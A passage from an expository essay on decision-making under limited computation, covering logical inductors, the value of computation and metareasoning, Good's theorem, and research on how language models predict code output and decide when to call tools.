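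Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 0.5 forever. A trader buys one share a day, and the proof appears on day 10. By then the trader has spent at most 5, and from then on it gains 0.5 a day without risk. A trader can also profit without knowing which claims are true. If "program 7 outputs 1" and "program 7 outputs 0" each cost 0.4, buying one share of each costs 0.8 and is sure to pay 1. Traders like this push prices towards coherence wherever an efficient program can find the incoherence.

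Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders and uses the first n of them on day n. For each trader k and each whole number b, it makes a copy that scales back its trades whenever it might otherwise lose more than b. It then merges the copies into one large trader, giving each the weight 2^(−k−b), so the merged trader can never lose more than 2 in total. Finally, the algorithm searches for prices at which the merged trader's orders for the day can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. The permitted gains shrink so fast that their sum over all days is finite, so the merged trader cannot exploit these prices. No single trader can exploit them either, because if one could, the merged trader could too.

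The search succeeds because each trader's orders vary continuously with price, so a trader that buys at a low price and sells at a high one must do neither at some price in between. Without continuity there might be no such price. An example is the claim "on day n, this claim costs less than 0.5". It is true and worth buying if its price is below 0.5, and false and worth selling otherwise, so a trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 0.5 would profit at every price. For a sequence of such claims, a logical inductor's prices on day n converge to 0.5, so close that the traders cannot determine which side of 0.5 they are on. The previous section's program D, which outputs the opposite of its predictor's answer, defeats every predictor that must answer 0 or 1, but a predictor that can answer with a price can sensibly give one near 0.5.

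### What the prices reflect before the proofs arrive

The most important theorems about logical inductors concern the probabilities they assign to claims before a proof is found. Being right eventually is easy, because a program could give every claim probability 0 until it found a proof and 1 from then on. Such a program would be useless to an agent that must bet before the proof arrives.

One theorem is that if a program can efficiently write down a sequence of claims φ₁, φ₂, … that all have proofs, however long, then the price of φₙ on day n tends to 1. If the price kept dropping below 0.99, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect 1, and repeat this at a later drop. The trader would gain at least 0.01 each time and never have more than 1 at stake.

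Suppose nobody had told the agent in the running example that its programs output only 0 or 1. Anyone with the source code can easily write down the claim "program n outputs 0 or 1", and a full run would prove it. For large n, a logical inductor assigns this claim a probability close to 1 by day n, even if program n would run until day 2ⁿ. The same applies to the claim that program n halts. If no program in a sequence ever halts, there may be no proof of that, but the probability assigned to "program n halts within f(n) steps" still tends to 0 for every computable function f. An inductor can therefore form useful expectations about halting, although it cannot solve the halting problem.

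This theorem does not settle the price of "program n outputs 1", which is true of some programs and false of others. A second theorem does so if the outputs are pseudorandom relative to the traders' budget, meaning that no efficient method can find a pattern in them. To make this precise, let an efficient method give each claim a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, such that the weights add up to infinity. For example, it might give weight 1 to programs with an even number of lines and 0 to the others. The method may also use the market's past and present prices. Let xᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such method,

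(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) tends to p as n grows.

So no efficient method can pick out a group of claims that is true more or less often than the rest. Under this condition, the theorem implies that the price of φₙ on day n tends to p. If the price kept falling below p − 0.05, a trader could buy on those days and gain at least 0.05 per share on average, as long as it limited its stake in claims not yet settled.

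The running example needs a small change before this theorem applies. Its programs all take 10¹⁵ steps, and an efficient trader may use any fixed number of steps per day, so some trader could run every program and the prices would approach 0 or 1. Suppose instead that program n takes 2ⁿ steps, that half of the programs output 1, and that no efficient method can tell which. The price of "program n outputs 1" on day n then approaches 0.5, so option B is worth about 0.5 and option A, worth 0.6, is the better choice. The obvious guess is also 0.5, and the theorem justifies it. If the prices kept straying from 0.5 by a fixed amount, a trader with limited computing power could make unlimited profits.

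Prices can also reflect a partial pattern in the outputs. Suppose half of the programs have an even number of lines, and 70 per cent of these output 1, compared with 30 per cent of the programs with an odd number. Suppose also that nothing else helps to predict the outputs. A stronger version of the theorem, which lets the frequency vary from claim to claim, implies that the prices tend to 0.7 for the even programs and 0.3 for the odd ones. The agent can then take B for the even programs and A for the odd ones, which earns 0.65 on average instead of 0.6.

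An agent can assign the right probabilities and still have a terrible record. Suppose the programs come in blocks, each ten times as long as the one before. All programs in a block have the same output, which nobody can predict or compute until the block is long over. The right probability that a program outputs 1 is 0.5 throughout. But after a block of a billion programs that all output 1, the agent has assigned 0.5 to a billion true claims. Garrabrant and colleagues can rule out a lasting bias if an efficient program can find out how the agent's earlier predictions turned out before the agent makes the next one.

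The agent in the running example gets less feedback than a logical inductor does. The deductive process eventually settles every provable claim regardless of the bets, but the agent sees the payoff of option B only if it takes B. If it starts with a price of 0.3 and always takes A, it may never discover that half of the programs output 1.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these results describe the long run. A logical inductor could set every price to zero on any finite number of days and still meet the criterion, so the criterion alone guarantees nothing about the price of a bet that the agent must make today.

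Nobody can compute how long to wait, either. Suppose a program could name, for each provable claim and each margin, a day after which the price stays within that margin of 1. One could then find out whether a given claim is provable by running two searches in parallel, one for a proof and one for a margin and a day, later than the day the program names, on which the price is outside that margin. If the claim is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, then by another theorem its price tends to a limit below 1, so the second search succeeds. This would decide provability for all claims, which is known to be impossible.

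The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It simulates more and more traders and finds the prices by brute-force search, and Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They suggested that someone might build a practical version for a narrow field, with simple traders and approximate prices, but left open whether it would work.

Even a fast logical inductor would not be a complete decision-maker. It cannot concentrate on the one program that matters today or choose what to think about next. An agent could compare the inductor's price for option B with the 0.6 from option A, but the theory has no rule for whether to buy a run. A BRIA, by contrast, learns directly from the rewards its choices earn.

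Kosoy's theory of optimal polynomial-time estimators is narrower. An estimator P answers questions x drawn at random from a given distribution, rather than pricing every mathematical claim. The correct answer f(x) is, say, 0 or 1. P is optimal if every other polynomial-time estimator Q satisfies E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε, where E is the average over the questions and ε becomes negligible as a parameter that sets their size grows. Kosoy shows that always answering 1/2 is optimal for some questions built from one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. This matches the market's price for pseudorandom outputs. Under suitable conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated (about 70 per cent of the claims to which they give 70 per cent are true) and obey versions of the usual rules for sums, products and conditional probabilities. If one can efficiently generate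 sample questions with good estimates of their answers, one can build one kind of optimal estimator by trying all short programs on the samples and using the one with the smallest error. For other problems, an optimal estimator may exist only if it is given a string of precomputed data. The theory suits bets that a known amount of computing will settle, such as the one on the number plate. Kosoy doubts that a claim like "there are no odd perfect numbers" has a meaningful probability, whereas a logical inductor puts a price on it.

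### How well language models predict code

Language models can immediately predict what a program will do, though their predictions can be wrong. A common test of this ability is CRUXEval, a set of 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines. The model receives a function and an input and has to state the output without running the code.

*CWM* (Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) presents Code World Model, a language model with 32 billion parameters trained on records of Python programs as they ran. Each record gives every line of code in the order it ran, with the values of the local variables before and after it. The training data covered more than 120 million functions, and the model gave the right output for 94.3 per cent of the functions in CRUXEval. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (Chen, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding the records to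 the training of a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, raised its CRUXEval score from 44.6 to 73.9 per cent. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, hardly changed, going from 18.6 to 18.4 per cent. This suggests that knowing what a short function does is a different skill from repairing a large program.

In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had another model rewrite such records as explanations in plain English, and discarded those that ended in the wrong output. Training on the explanations raised the CRUXEval score of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, from 37.5 to 68.0 per cent, and that of the larger Qwen2.5-7B from 48.5 to 75.5 per cent. They then used reinforcement learning on harder programs, which were solutions to programming-contest problems. The reward was +1 for a correct output and −1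 for a wrong one. The 7B model reached 79.7 per cent on one set of these programs and 77.3 per cent on another, compared with 75.7 and 71.8 per cent for a version not trained on the explanations.

The models could also predict the outputs of programs they had written. After training in both writing code and predicting its output, Code World Model predicted 80.2 and 86.5 per cent of outputs correctly on two sets of its own solutions, compared with 57.7 and 68.6 per cent for the original release. Maimon and colleagues then had models write several solutions to a problem, predict each one's output on the example tests, and submit the one predicted to pass the most tests. This raised the share of problems solved by up to 5.5 percentage points without running any of the solutions. Running them would have raised it only slightly more.

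Such a prediction does not necessarily save computing. A model that writes out every step of a run is executing the program, and it uses far more computing power than an ordinary Python interpreter would. Both teams left out contest programs whose runs had more than 10,000 recorded events, and a run of 10¹⁵ steps is about a hundred billion times longer than that. A forecast helps the bounded agent only if it skips most of the steps. The English explanations skip some, for instance by summarising a loop that reverses a string one character at a time. Researchers also try to skip most of the steps when they estimate a neural network's behaviour from its weights instead of from test runs.

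Chen and colleagues tested longer runs. They collected 400 cases from 371 Python and C++ programs, mostly solutions to contest problems, and asked models four questions about each case. Two questions were about the final output, one for an input with a short run and one for an input with a longer run. The other two were about the values of certain variables during the longer run, one at a point inside a loop and one just after the loop ended. One program, for example, goes through its loop 5 times for the short input and 1,002 times for the long one. The models had no tools and could not run code. The researchers tested three of the four models both with extended reasoning, in which the model works through a problem before answering, and with reasoning off or at its minimum.

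| Model and reasoning setting | Output, short run | Output, longer run | Values inside loop | Values after loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 93.0 | 77.0 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, minimal | 46.2 | 32.9 | 7.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high | 91.5 | 71.0 | 52.8 | 39.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off | 19.2 | 14.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5.3, high | 87.2 | 64.5 | 36.2 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, high | 82.0 | 44.2 | 16.5 | 14.5 |
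| Qwen3.8-27B, off | 12.2 | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

*Percentage of completed answers that were exactly right, from Chen and colleagues.*

Reasoning makes the largest difference. Over all four questions, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 74.8 per cent of the time with high reasoning and 25.2 per cent with minimal reasoning. One would expect such a gap if the models mostly worked through the programs instead of seeing the answer immediately. But the scores do not show whether a model simulated the run, found a formula that replaces the loop, or recognised a familiar algorithm.

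Predictions are less accurate for longer runs. Among 2,397 pairs of Python predictions that differed only in the input, accuracy was 16 percentage points lower on the longer run. In 528 pairs only the prediction for the shorter run was right, and in 147 only the prediction for the longer run was. The experiment did not separate the possible causes, which include long loops, large numbers, different paths through the code, different values and longer answers. When Chen and colleagues compared predictions within the same question type and model setting, and considered the length of a run together with the most data it held at any one time, neither was clearly linked to errors. The number of branches in the source code was not consistently linked to errors either.

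The hardest cases came from a single routine in NetworkX, a widely used Python library, that finds the cheapest way to send goods through a network. GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning answered 6 of 120 questions about it correctly, and the other six settings produced no correct answers. One routine can't represent library code in general, but the result shows that a high average score is weak evidence of accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of program.

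The researchers also tried to help GPT-5.6 Sol skip steps in 12 difficult programs by giving it a fact that summarised the repeated work, such as a recurrence or an invariant. When the model had to return only the output, it got 26 of 36 answers right with this hint and 24 without it. When it also had to explain its reasoning, it got 24 right either way. A difference of two answers in such a small trial is not evidence that the hints helped. Even when a long computation has a useful regularity, a predictor may not be able to use it to work out the exact output.

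The agent in the running example needs only a probability on the correct side of 0.6, not certainty about the output. Suppose a model were right about 77 per cent of the programs, whether it predicted 0 or 1. By taking B whenever the model predicted 1 and A otherwise, the agent would earn about 0.685 on average instead of 0.6. Nobody has shown that a model can predict this accurately for runs of 10¹⁵ steps. If the outputs are pseudorandom relative to the model's computing budget, its predictions will be right only about half the time, and the agent should keep its probability at 0.5.

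## Deciding whether a run is worth its cost

An agent that gives today's program a probability of 0.5 of outputting 1 should take A if it has to choose without a run. Before choosing, it must decide whether to pay 0.05 for a run. That depends on how much the run's report could improve its choice, which the agent can estimate without being able to predict the report.

### The value of one run

The standard definition comes from work that the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald published in 1991. As *Learning to select computations* (2017) restates it, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computing this involves. For a single run followed by a choice, the formula is

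VOC = E[maxₐ EU(a | r)] − maxₐ EU(a) − cost,

where EU(a) is the expected payoff of option a on the agent's present beliefs, EU(a | r) is its expected payoff after the report r, and E is the average over the possible reports.

Without the run, the agent in the example takes A and earns 0.6. With the run, it always takes the better option and averages 0.8, or 0.75 after the fee, so the run's net value is 0.15.

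Now suppose the agent thinks the program has only a 0.1 probability of outputting 1. A free run would raise the agent's average payoff by 0.04, to 0.64. The fee is larger than that, so the agent should take A without running the program. In general, if p is the probability of a 1, the gain before the fee is 0.4p when p is below 0.6. When p is above 0.6, the agent would take B without a run, and the gain is 0.6(1 − p). The gain is largest, at 0.24, when p is 0.6 and the agent is indifferent between the options. It exceeds the fee when p is between 0.125 and about 0.917.

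These figures assume that the report is always right. If the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, B is worth 0.9 after a report of 1, and the agent still takes A after a report of 0. At p = 0.5 the average before the fee is then 0.75, and the value of the run falls to 0.10. At 70 per cent accuracy the value is zero. At 60 per cent, a report of 1 makes B worth no more than A, so even a free report would be useless. (The agent has to learn the accuracy from the machine's record.)

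The agent doesn't need to forecast today's answer to do this calculation. At p = 0.5 it already plans to take A, so a report of 0 changes nothing, and a report of 1 makes it switch to an option worth 0.4 more. The gain of 0.2 is the chance that the report changes the choice (0.5) times the benefit when it does (0.4). An agent could estimate both numbers from earlier rounds without knowing anything about how the programs work.

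Hibbard, in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe*, makes a similar point about an agent deciding whether to acquire more computing power. Such an agent relies on approximations because its resources are limited. It cannot use those resources to work out what it would compute with greater ones in the time its environment allows. Hibbard's proposed agent instead calculates how much reward followed each of its past actions, adds these figures to its observations, and learns a model that predicts them. The model can then include the effect of extra resources on reward. Hibbard's example is chess, where Diogo Ferreira found an approximate relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and its Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. The relation lets a programmer predict how well a deeper-searching version will play before building it, without knowing any of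 the moves it will make. The prediction depends on the relation, which may not hold at depths that nobody has tried.

### Several computations at once

Often an agent can buy more than one computation and choose the next after seeing the last result. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, call this a metalevel decision problem, to distinguish it from the object-level problem of choosing between options such as A and B. Its states are the lists of results the agent might have so far. In each state, the agent either performs another computation at a cost of c, or stops and takes the option that now has the highest expected payoff. The value of a policy is

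E[−cN + maxᵢ μᵢ],

where N is the number of computations the agent performs and μᵢ is the expected payoff of option i when it stops. A deadline or a fixed budget fits into the same framework if the state also records the time or money already spent.

The best policy may be hard to find, but an agent that simplifies the problem by valuing each computation as if it were the last can miss runs that are worthwhile only together. Suppose the bet changes so that option B pays 1 if two programs give the same output, and all four pairs of outputs are equally likely. One report alone leaves the probability of a match at 0.5, so it cannot change the agent's choice, and its net value is −0.05. An agent that judges runs one at a time therefore never makes the first run, even though the two reports together raise the average payoff from 0.6 to 0.8 for a total fee of 0.10, a net gain of 0.10.

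Hay and colleagues prove that the shortcut may stop too early but never continues when the best policy would stop. They also show that stopping is safe if the shortcut would stop in the present state and in every state the agent could reach by computing further. The bet on two programs fails this condition, because once the agent has one report, the shortcut would recommend getting the other.

The shortcut can still work well in practice, although Russell and Wefald showed in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* that the assumption behind it is untenable in general. They used the shortcut to choose which lines of play an Othello program should examine. The program soundly beat a standard search that scored positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions.

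The value of a computation also depends on what else is available to the agent. A language model that predicts 77 per cent of the programs correctly would help an agent with no outside computer, but an agent that can buy a run for 0.05 gains nothing from the prediction. The prediction changes the agent's probability of a 1 to 0.77 or 0.23, but the run is worth buying either way, so the agent still averages 0.75, as it would have without the model.

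Hay and colleagues give a similar example with three options. The first is worth −1.5 or 1.5, the second is worth 0.25 or 1.75, and each value is equally likely. The third has a known value. The agent can learn the value of either uncertain option, but each look subtracts 0.2 from its total. If the known value is 0, the agent should look at the first option, because learning that the second is worth only 0.25 would not by itself make it switch. If the known value is 1, it should start with the second, because it would switch to the third if the second turned out to be worth 0.25. So no method that scores each computation without regard to the other options can always choose the right one.

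This is one reason Hay and colleagues object to choosing simulations by methods designed for bandit problems. In a bandit problem, a gambler learns about slot machines by playing them, so trying a bad machine costs money. Many Go programs used such methods to decide which moves to simulate. But simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one, and bandit methods avoid options that look bad, even when another simulation might reveal that they are good. They also have no rule for when to stop simulating and move. The rules that Hay and colleagues derived from the metalevel problem did better than bandit methods in tests on one-shot decisions and in Go. The agent in the running example can likewise use a run to learn about option B without taking it.

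Two results limit how much computing is worth buying. First, the average number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the running example, perfect information is worth 0.2 and a run costs 0.05, so the best policy buys at most four reports on average, however many machines are for hire. The second result applies when the agent chooses between a safe option that pays λ and a risky one that pays 1 with an unknown frequency, with all frequencies equally likely at first. If each simulation of the risky option costs c, the best policy performs at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 of them, which is 237 when λ is 0.6 and c is 0.001. This limit exists because each simulation shifts the estimate less than the one before.

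Some problems have no such limit in individual cases. Suppose the safe option pays 0.5 and the risky one succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with both rates equally likely. Each simulated success doubles the odds of the higher rate, and each failure halves them. After equal numbers of successes and failures, the agent is back at its original beliefs. If a simulation was worth its cost at the start, another is worth it now, because the money already spent can't be recovered. An unlucky agent can therefore follow the best policy and still spend more on simulations than the decision was worth.

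### The cost of deciding what to compute

Choosing which computations to perform is itself a computation. In the running example it takes a few arithmetic operations, but in general it can take more work than the original decision. The agent might first work out whether this choice is worth computing, but that is a third problem that also takes computation, and the same question arises about it.

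Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, trace the difficulty to what a theory of rationality evaluates. Perfect rationality requires the best action at every instant, which is impossible if choosing takes time. A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually find the action that would have been best when it started thinking. A chess program could meet this standard even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. In 1971, I. J. Good proposed type II rationality, in which the agent maximises expected utility after allowing for the time and computation that deliberation uses. On Russell and Subramanian's reading, this means finding the best combination of computations and action for each decision, but any agent would need further computation to find it.

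Their alternative, bounded optimality, evaluates the agent's whole program. For a machine M in an environment E, the best program is

l* = the program l in L(M) that maximises V(l, M, E),

where L(M) is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected utility that results when M runs l in E. The time a program spends on deciding what to compute already affects its score, because the environment moves on while the machine works. This removes the need for a further level of reasoning. A program that always deliberates perfectly about its computations may score worse than one that follows a crude rule.

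In the running example, a designer can work out in advance that a run is worthwhile if p is between 0.125 and 0.917. The agent then needs two comparisons per round. The calculation takes the designer some effort, but only once, and the agent can use the rule for a million rounds.

Bounded optimality defines the best program but doesn't give a designer a way to find it. Russell and Subramanian show how to find it for a simple class of machines, which they illustrate with an automated mail sorter. They also define a weaker standard, which allows a program a machine faster by some constant factor to match the best program on sufficiently hard problems. Both standards depend on the environment. If the outside computer's owner doubles the fee, the thresholds in the example become wrong, and an agent that only follows the rule will not notice.

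Training can do part of the designer's work. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, describe a method that Nicolò De Sabbata and colleagues published in 2024 for teaching a language model how long to reason before answering. For a question x with the correct answer y, a chain of reasoning z earns the reward

log P(y | z, x) − log P(y | x) − γ · length(z).

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer, and the last is a penalty of γ for each token, the unit of text that the model reads and writes. Models trained this way wrote shorter chains for easy problems and longer ones for hard problems. They learned a habit of how much to compute instead of solving a metalevel problem for each question.

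### Acting while the result is pending

So far we have assumed that the agent receives the report as soon as it requests the run. But a run of 10¹⁵ steps may take hours or days, during which the world changes and the agent may have to act. In *Resource-bounded and Time-critical Reasoning* (2003), Greenwald and Zilberstein therefore stress how physical actions, which change the world directly, interact with inferential ones.

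The cost of a run includes the delay it causes. If each hour of delay reduces the payoff of both options by 0.02, a five-hour run costs 0.15 in total, including 0.10 for the delay, and is still worthwhile at p = 0.5. The gain falls to zero if the run takes seven and a half hours.

The agent can prepare for a report it can't predict by planning a response to each possible result: take B if the report is 1 and A if it is 0. If there is a firm deadline, the plan also needs a default in case no report arrives in time. Here the default is A, the better option on present beliefs. If the report arrives in time with probability q, and whether it does is independent of the output, the plan's expected value is 0.8q + 0.6(1 − q) − 0.05. This exceeds 0.6 when q is above 0.25, so a run can be worth doing even if it will probably be late.

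If the agent can reverse its default, it need not wait for the report. Suppose it can take A immediately and later exchange it for B at a charge of 0.1. The agent then gains 0.3 instead of 0.4 from a report of 1, and the run is worth 0.10 after the fee. If the default is irreversible, taking it before the report arrives gives up everything the report could have been worth.

Complete branching plans soon become too large. Twenty pending yes-or-no reports have about a million possible combinations of answers, and preparing for each would take computing power the agent could use elsewhere. The agent can prepare only the branches in which it will have to act quickly, and leave the rest until it knows which reports have arrived.

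Some algorithms give more useful results than others when stopped early. An anytime algorithm always has an answer available and improves it with more time. For example, many chess programs search one move ahead, then two, then three, so if time runs out they can play the best move from the last complete search. A contract algorithm needs its time limit at the start so it can fit its work to that limit, and it may have nothing useful to return if stopped before then. The program in the running example is closer to a contract algorithm because it has no output until it stops.

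An agent can turn a contract algorithm into an anytime one by running it with a limit of one hour, then two, four, eight and so on, and keeping the latest result. The worst time to interrupt it is just before a run ends. Just before the eight-hour run ends, for example, nearly 15 hours have passed, and the best available result comes from the four-hour run. Once the first run has finished, the agent therefore needs at most about four times as long as it would if it had known the right limit in advance.

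An agent running an anytime algorithm has to decide when to stop it. *Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) plots two curves over time, the value of the decision the agent could make at each moment and the cost of the computing so far. The agent should stop where the value exceeds the cost by the most. Suppose the first hour of computing adds 0.1 to the expected payoff, each later hour adds half as much as the one before, and an hour costs 0.02. The agent should stop after the third hour, which adds 0.025, because the fourth would add only 0.0125. Comparing one hour at a time works here because the gains shrink steadily. It would fail for the program in the running example, where every hour but the last adds nothing.

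Ordinary computer systems are not designed to compare the resources a process uses with the value of letting it continue. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, points out that an operating system limits a running process from outside, and that the process's termination is simply an event.

### When more computation makes things worse

If the run is free and waiting has no downside, it seems obvious that the agent should accept. Good proved a theorem to this effect in 1967. Torsell (2024) explains in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why one should prefer probabilities that take more evidence into account. The mathematician Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and the logician Janina Hosiasson had published a closely related argument in 1931.

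The proof compares choosing before an observation with choosing after it. Let f(j, k) be the part of option j's expected payoff that comes from the cases in which the observation has result k. Then

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

On the left side, the agent picks the best option for each result, while on the right it has to pick one option for all results. In the running example, option A contributes 0.3 when the output is 1 and 0.3 when it is 0, while B contributes 0.5 and 0. The left side is therefore 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and the right side is the larger of 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.6. The two sides are equal only if one option is best whatever the result, in which case observing the result could not have improved the choice.

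Good worked within Savage's decision theory, which assumes logical omniscience, but an agent can apply the argument to a run by treating the run's two possible outputs as two ways the world might be. The proof then holds if the agent's probabilities for the output and the report are coherent and it updates them by Bayes' rule. An agent with incoherent probabilities has no such guarantee.

The theorem has other conditions. The philosopher Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, lists several cases in which a rational agent turns down free information. In the simplest, a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography can first learn who the novel's villain is. Knowing the villain would spoil the novel, so the information changes what one of the options is worth.

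In another of Schwarz's cases, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box and may look out of the window first. A reliable predictor has already filled the boxes. If she expected the agent to look, she put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. If not, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. The agent thinks both predictions equally likely. Schwarz evaluates the case by causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its choice can bring about and treats the prediction as already fixed. If the agent doesn't look, it takes the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this and takes the black box, a choice it expected beforehand to pay only $0.50. What it sees outside is irrelevant, but looking changes its beliefs about the boxes and leads it to the worse choice.

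Newcomb's problem shows how computation can have the same effect. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected it to take both. Suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box before it chooses. Whatever it sees, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so an agent that looks will take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves the opaque box empty. An agent that was going to decline to look and take only the opaque box would have received the $1,000,000.

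An agent with enough computing power can find out what is in the box without opening it, by simulating the predictor. Gary Drescher, a writer on decision theory, proposed a version of the problem in which the predictor has less computing power than the agent. She cannot simulate the agent, so she reasons from a general understanding of its decision theory and computing power. The agent follows updateless decision theory, which means it chooses the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. This theory normally recommends taking one box, because the prediction depends on the policy. But if the agent can fully simulate the predictor, it can deduce her prediction with certainty, so it no longer regards the prediction as depending on its choice and takes both boxes. She can work this out too, so the agent gets only $1,000. A weaker agent that could not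 simulate her would take one box and get $1,000,000.

The forum post *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* discusses a related game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and an agent that can simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote. Otherwise, both receive nothing. A human who knows that the agent will simulate them and choose the best reply can write 9. The agent predicts this and does best by writing 1. The human benefits from the agent's greater computing power because the human can rely on the agent to use it.

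In each case, the agent loses because of what others expect it to do with the result. If the predictor knew that the agent would run the simulation and then ignore it, she would still fill the box. But it is hard to specify which results an agent should ignore, and defenders of causal decision theory deny that the two-boxing agent made a mistake. They argue that the money is either there or not by the time the agent chooses, and that the predictor has simply rewarded a different kind of agent. The bet in the running example avoids this difficulty because the program's output does not depend on whether the agent buys a run, and nobody sets the payoffs by predicting the agent.

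### How language models decide whether to call a tool

Each time a language model could use a calculator, a search engine or another program, it decides whether the run is worthwhile. In 2026 several groups measured how well models make this decision.

In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator. Each model did every task three times: without the tool, with the tool required, and with the model choosing whether to use it. The researchers compared the first two conditions to see whether a call helped on each question. One web search task was to describe 500 people, places and other entities from real chat logs.

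| Model | No search | Always search | Model decides | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.87 (60%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.83 (57%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
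| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |

*Scores on the entity task, with the share of questions on which the model searched in brackets, from Wu and colleagues.*

The Llama model always searched and the Mistral model never did, so neither model's choice depended on the question. GPT-5.5 searched on about a third of the questions and scored no better than it did without search. The last column overstates what a better rule for when to search could achieve, because it counts the better of two answers after the researchers have scored both. GPT-5.5's answers also vary somewhat at random, so the better of two would tend to score higher than a single answer even if neither used search.

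Without a tool, GPT-OSS-120B gave poor or middling answers to 350 of the 500 questions and good answers to the other 150. Search improved 44 per cent of the poor or middling answers but made 32 per cent of the good ones worse.

Wu and colleagues distinguish a model's need for a tool, which is how badly it does alone, from the tool's utility, which is how much a call improves the answer. Need limits utility, because a model that already has a perfect answer cannot gain from a call. They trained small classifiers to predict both from a model's hidden state, the internal numbers it computes while reading a question. The classifiers generally predicted need more accurately than the models' own statements did. Ranking questions by predicted need also improved scores when the number of calls was limited. Utility was much harder to predict, because it also depends on what the tool will return. Similarly,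 the agent in the running example can tell from its own beliefs that a report is worth at most 0.2, but it needs to know the machine's accuracy to work out how much of that value it will get.

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a set of tests that vary in how much they require a tool. Its 18 kinds of task cover arithmetic, factual knowledge and tracing procedures, at three levels of difficulty. An easy arithmetic task is 235 × 48, while a hard one involves numbers in the trillions. With no special instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can solve unaided. Telling the models that tools were expensive reduced useful calls as well as needless ones. For Qwen3-4B, each call avoided per task lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points on easy tasks and 42 on hard ones. Asking models to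 reason first about whether they needed a tool helped some of them, but Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent because it described tool calls instead of making them.

The hidden states were more informative. Sun and colleagues first recorded which tasks each model failed without tools. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict these failures from the model's hidden state just before it began to answer. Given one task that needed a tool and one that did not, the probes ranked the pair correctly 89 to 96 per cent of the time across six models. They also worked within each difficulty level, so they did more than separate easy tasks from hard ones. But the training and test tasks came from the same 18 kinds, so the probes may partly have recognised the kind of task. The result also does not establish that the models use this information themselves, although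 the paper's title says they know it. The probes were still useful. When the researchers began each answer with a sentence based on the probe's prediction, tool calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by 1.7 per cent.

In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied single tool calls by an agent that answers questions about images, using tools for jobs such as reading text and finding objects. They asked the agent for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. Of these calls, 11.8 per cent corrected a wrong answer, 9.9 per cent spoiled a right one, and the rest did not change whether the agent's answer was correct. Calls in the last group may still have been useful, because a result may matter only in combination with a later one, as in the bet on two programs.

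Good's theorem requires an agent to update properly on what it learns, and the harmful calls show what happens when it does not. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues inserted a false tool report that an object plainly visible in an image was absent. The model gave a probability of 0.99 to seeing the object after a correct report and 0.14 after the false one. A warning to distrust reports that contradicted the image raised the second figure only to 0.46. An agent that gives a report too much weight can lose by consulting a tool even when the call uses no resources. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to block calls that seemed unlikely to help. With it, the agent used 64 to 69 per cent as many tokens as before, with little change in average accuracy.

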